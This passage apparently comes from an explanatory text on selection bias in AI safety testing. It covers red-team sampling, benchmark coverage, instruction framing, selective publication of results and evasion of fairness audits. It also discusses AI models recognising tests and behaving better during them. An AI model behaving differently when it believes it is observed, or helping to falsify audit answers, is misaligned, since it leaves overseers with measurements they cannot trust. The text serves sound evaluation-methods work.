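The test results can't show which row is right. They provide one number, s, and every value of L has a true rate that would produce it. A larger test measures s more precisely but doesn't narrow down L. If the company had 4,000 cases selected in the same way and 600 failures, a true rate of 1.7% with L = 10 would fit those results exactly as well as a true rate of 35% with L = 1/3.

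The company can instead report the value of L at which its finding disappears. For a limit t on the failure rate, this is

L* = [s / (1 − s)] / [t / (1 − t)].

With a limit of 5%, L* is 3.4, so the finding that the group's failure rate exceeds 5% holds unless failures were at least 3.4 times as likely as passes to enter the test. The low end of the 95% interval, 7%, gives an L* of only 1.4, so mild selection combined with chance could explain the result. Selection by a factor of 3.4 may be implausible if the company drew prompts from its logs without looking at the responses, but it would be ordinary for a set built from user complaints.

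Epidemiologists face the same problem when illness affects who enters a study. *The Directions of Selection Bias* (2016) describes Sander Greenland's suggestion to assume a range of selection factors and divide the result by each. In its example, a study of sudden infant death, the odds ratio for mothers' use of antibiotics in pregnancy was 1.42, so dividing by a selection factor of 1.42 would remove the association. *Bounding Bias Due to Selection* (2018) derives simple formulas for the largest bias that selection could cause.

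The formula is uninformative if a red team keeps only its successful attacks, because failures without passes can't be used to estimate how often failures occur. The observed failure rate is then 100%, and the formula returns 100% for every L.

### Comparing groups selected in the same way

An evaluator can still compare groups after selection on failure if L is the same in every cell, because L then multiplies all the odds equally and cancels out of their ratios. In the example, long prompts in other languages have about 17 times the odds of failure of short English prompts. With L = 10 in both cells, the true failure rates would be 1.7% and 0.1%, and the odds ratio would still be about 17.

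A red team is unlikely to search every cell equally hard, though. If the team included a Yoruba speaker who was especially good at finding failures, L would be higher for Yoruba, and a decision tree might report a subgroup that reflects the speaker's skill. Before interpreting a tree grown on red-team data, an evaluator should check how much time and how many attempts went into each kind of prompt.

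### Requests that nobody tested

No value of L can correct for requests that had no chance of entering the test. Suppose 5% of real use consists of such requests, and the estimate of 2.75% is right for the other 95%. The failure rate in all real use then lies between 0.95 × 2.75%, or 2.6%, if the assistant never fails on the untested requests, and 2.6% + 5%, or 7.6%, if it always fails on them. The arithmetic is the same as for missing grades, though here the requests were never run.

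A few tests of the missing kinds of request would narrow this range. If the company drew 60 prompts at random from the untested 5% and found no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate there would be about 5%. The top of the range would then fall from 7.6% to about 2.9%, ignoring sampling error in the original estimate.

Evaluators can do this only if they know what is missing, and most published safety tests don't include that information. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 34% included a statement of which risks they left out. Most (81%) tested only risks their designers had defined in advance. Another 16% used methods such as automated attacks to find new versions of known problems, and just two benchmarks were designed to find kinds of failure that nobody had anticipated.

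In 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only result was a pass or fail rate. Yu and colleagues recommend calling such a rate an "observed frequency" instead of a probability of unsafe behaviour. They also propose multiplying the share of harmful prompts that a model doesn't refuse by how common such prompts are in real use. For Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, they combined a benchmark's refusal rates with how common each topic is in WildChat, the public collection of chats.

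The paper's idea is sound, but two of its four published results don't match its own formula. The paper gives about 11.5 exposures per 1,000 queries for violence and extremism and 1.2 for sexual content. Multiplying its stated rates instead gives about 1.5 and 9.0, so sexual content has the higher exposure rate.

Even with the right arithmetic, post-stratification by topic corrects only for how common each topic is. It assumes that the benchmark's violent prompts are as hard to refuse as the violent prompts people send. If the benchmark's designers chose prompts because models failed on them, the estimated failure rates will be too high.

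### How instructions affect what red teams find

Red teams sample the space of possible attacks unevenly because they follow instructions about what to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from a single line to more than 500 words. Some covered any bad behaviour, while others named one risk area and listed its subcategories.

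They then tested the effect of the instructions in an experiment:

1. They took instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite them for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail. This gave 45 versions.
2. The same model wrote 100 attack prompts from each version and refined them with a fixed procedure.
3. Five target models received the prompts, and another model judged the 20,812 usable responses.

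The kind of harm testers were told to look for mattered nearly as much as which model they attacked. It typically shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for the choice of model. At a success rate of 17%, a factor of 1.24 raises the rate to about 20%. Both factors are rough because they come from only three kinds of harm and five models.

The level of detail in the instructions had different effects for different harms. Attacks on one target, GLM-5.2, succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions asked for physical harm in general and 5.3% when they named a specific severe harm. A report based only on the specific version would make the model look much safer, although part of the difference arises because the two versions asked for different things.

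Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harmful behaviour (21.7%, compared with 14.4% without) and less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%, compared with 18.7% without). This evidence is weaker, because within each of the five original exercises either all the instructions had examples or none did, so some other difference between the exercises could explain the gap. Together, all the factors in the statistical model, including the choice of target, explained only about a tenth of the variation in which attacks succeeded.

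Feffer and colleagues conclude that a red-teaming exercise can't certify the absence of harms that its instructions didn't cover. They want red teams to publish the instructions with the results, or at least describe them where the full text could help attackers. If the company in the example told its testers to look for dangerous medical advice, their report would provide very little evidence about fraud.

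### Results that a developer can leave out

A developer can select whole test runs as well as single cases. Suppose the assistant fails on 15% of long prompts in other languages. A random set of 40 such prompts would have about a 5% chance of showing a failure rate of 5% or less. If the developer ran ten separate sets and published only the best one, the chance of reporting 5% or less would rise to 39%. Picking the worst of many subgroups creates the same kind of bias, but here it makes the assistant look safer.

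*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that the voting site Chatbot Arena let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in one month.

To measure the effect, the researchers entered two identical copies of a small model under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The gap was well within the margins of error, so someone who can choose between two scores gains an advantage without improving the model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine models ranked between them.

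Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they don't show how much Meta gained. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and supplied the models for the experiment. Arena scores measure user preference, not safety, but a developer could select among safety results in the same way. Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish every score and stop developers from withdrawing any.

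Leaving out individual cases can be very hard to detect. In *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019) studied a decision-maker who publishes part of its records as evidence of fairness. In one simulation, a lender approved one group 20 percentage points more often than another. The lender could select 200 of its 1,000 decisions to publish so that the gap among them was under 10 points, while the applicants' incomes still looked like those of the population.

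An auditor compared these incomes with those of 200 other people from the population. With the best choice of records, the auditor's tests flagged the sample about 5% of the time, as often as they would flag an honest one. The auditor had no decisions for the 200 other people, so it could compare only the recorded features. Fukuchi and colleagues conclude that passing such an audit isn't enough evidence of fairness. So a safety test set can match real use perfectly on language, length and topic and still leave out most of the failures.

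An auditor with more data can do better. Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, considered a supervisor who can see the full dataset, including the decisions. They tried to make seven unfair datasets look fair and checked the resulting samples with seven statistical tests. They measured fairness as the rate of favourable decisions in the worse-treated group divided by the rate in the better-treated group. Many rules require this ratio to be at least 0.8.

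On a public health insurance dataset, undetected samples raised this ratio from 0.32 to at most 0.35 when they contained a tenth of the data, and didn't raise it at all when they contained a fifth. On a bank fraud dataset, an undetected sample raised the ratio from 0.35 to a perfect 1, and even the larger samples reached 0.80. Only about 1% of the cases in that dataset were positive, so small changes were enough to raise the ratio.

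Safety failures are often that rare too. The company could halve its measured failure rate by removing 17 of the 34 failures from its 2,000 test cases, less than 1% of the data. Lafargue and colleagues advise auditors to require large samples, combine several tests, keep access to the full data and avoid letting the audited company choose the sample.

A company that knows which prompts belong to an audit can change its answers to them, even if the prompts were chosen independently. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate that changing two answers out of 400 can hide a gap of one percentage point between two equally large groups. They cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches itself and deleted the advertisements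 it found.

Auditors can compare some answers with ones they obtained separately, but if only a few were altered, they will probably miss them. If the company altered 2 of 400 answers and the auditor checked 20 at random, the chance of catching at least one would be about 10%. Godinot and colleagues therefore have the company answer a much larger set of questions, and they use encryption to hide from it which answers the auditor reads. To be confident of passing, the company would have to falsify many more answers, which makes detection more likely.

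They present the method for yes-or-no decisions but say it extends to other settings. A language model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs, so an auditor would need repeated runs to tell manipulation from ordinary variation. Auditors also need to keep some of their reference information private. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proves that a platform that knows all the reference information can always appear both fair and honest.

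### When a model recognises the test

Random selection and honest reporting don't help if the assistant behaves differently during a test. The company would have the right prompts and accurate grades, but the measured failure rate would describe only how the assistant behaves when it recognises a test. An L below 1 can express the size of the resulting error, and in the earlier example, where the true rate was 30%, L would be about 0.4. Records of how the company chose its prompts would not help anyone estimate L.

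This effect is hard to measure. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) say that claims about models recognising evaluations need to state the conditions, denominators and scoring procedures. If a developer reports that a model recognised 30% of tests, readers need to know which tests were used and how the developer judged recognition. They also need to know how often the model suspects a test in real conversations, because if it does so in 28% of them, it barely distinguishes the two.

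A model may also recognise a test without changing its behaviour. In the example, the assistant failed on none of the 20 prompts it recognised and on 30% of the others. But blatantly harmful prompts may be easier to recognise as tests and easier to refuse. If so, the assistant would have passed those 20 anyway, and its true failure rate would be 15%. A fair comparison needs the same kinds of request in settings that do and don't look like tests. Deployment simulation, which replays real conversations, can help, and monitoring failures after release provides a further check.

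### What adversarial results can still show

A verified failure proves that the model can fail in that way, no matter how the tester found it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this use of red teaming as an "existence proof". For a severe failure, such as detailed help with a weapon, one example may be enough reason to delay a release.

Someone must first check whether the response is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts about political activities that another study had treated as violations of OpenAI's policy. They judged only one a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless. A model that answered all ten would have a 100% attack success rate without clearly being unsafe.

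If the failures come from real traffic, they also provide a lower limit on the failure rate. In the example, the assistant handles 80,000 long prompts in other languages each month. Six verified failures among these prompts in one month would show a failure rate of at least 6 in 80,000, or 0.0075%, for that month. This limit is far too low to be a useful estimate, but it holds regardless of how people found the failures.

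Adversarial tests can also be used to compare models under one fixed procedure, with the same prompts, number of attempts, settings and standard of judgment. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison that allowed two attack methods different numbers of attempts. One method had a reported success rate of 89% and the other 31%, but the first could choose the best of 392 responses to each prompt while the second had one response. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so the difference in reported rates is weak evidence of which method is better.

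Using the same judge doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Suppose two models both fail on 50% of prompts. For the first, the judge misses 24% of the failures and wrongly flags 16% of the passes. For the second, it misses 10% and wrongly flags 30%. The judge is 80% accurate for both models, but their measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. Evaluators should therefore have people check a sample of the judge's decisions for each model separately.

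A fixed set of prompts can also be unfair to the model that testers used to build it. If a red team collects 100 prompts on which assistant A fails, A's failure rate on the set is 100%. Assistant B might fail on 40 of them and look much safer, even if B fails just as often as A in real use, on different prompts. The red team could reverse the ranking by collecting prompts on which B fails instead.

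In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 models in turn to filter easy questions out of tests of language understanding. They found that the ranking of the tested models could depend heavily on which model did the filtering. The filtering also kept too many questions on which human annotators disagreed. In smaller experiments with questions that people had written to defeat a particular model, that model's score fell disproportionately.

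A fairer method is to attack every model afresh with the same instructions, attackers and number of attempts. The results would still apply only to that kind of attack. If the attackers had developed their techniques on assistant A, the comparison could still favour B.

### Random draws, complete logs and a second sample

An independent party can protect most directly against a developer leaving out failures by drawing the cases at random from the full list of real requests. The list also needs checking, because the developer could remove awkward conversations before handing it over. If privacy prevents outsiders from reading the conversations, they could choose the case numbers and have a grader both sides accept work inside the company.

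Complete logs show how many attempts and test runs produced the published results. Six successful attacks are a 15% success rate if there were 40 attempts, but only 0.15% if there were 4,000. The logs should include abandoned runs, discarded model versions, every response and the settings used. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because existing records weren't detailed enough to reanalyse.

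However, even a complete log gives the success rate only among the red team's attempts. Attackers write prompts that ordinary users rarely send, so records of those prompts don't show how the assistant handles ordinary requests.

Recorded selection probabilities can make the estimated failure rate correct on average, provided the cases started as a random sample of real requests. In the first row of the earlier table, the red team kept every failure and a tenth of the passes. Weighting each failure by 1 and each pass by 10 gives an estimated failure rate of 6 / (6 + 340), or 1.7%. These weights work because they depend on the outcome as well as the recorded features. *Causal bounds for outcome-dependent sampling in observational studies* (2020) notes that such probabilities are known when researchers fix them in the design, but may otherwise be unknown. The company should therefore write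 down its rule for keeping cases before it looks at the responses.

If nobody recorded the probabilities, a random sample beside the adversarial one can supply the missing information. Suppose the company draws 200 long prompts in other languages at random and finds 10 failures, a rate of 5%. Comparing the odds in the two sets gives

L = (0.15 / 0.85) / (0.05 / 0.95) = 3.4.

Given the random sample's 95% interval of 2.7% to 9.0%, L could be anywhere from about 2 to 6, even before counting the chance error in the original 40 cases. The estimate also applies only to prompts collected in the same way, so a new red team with different instructions would have a different L.

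Once the company has the random sample, it can estimate the failure rate directly and no longer needs L. The adversarial cases remain useful for finding severe failures that 200 random prompts would probably miss and for showing engineers what to fix. The company should report the two sets separately, because pooling them would give 16 failures in 240 cases, or 6.7%, a figure that depends on how many adversarial cases the company included.
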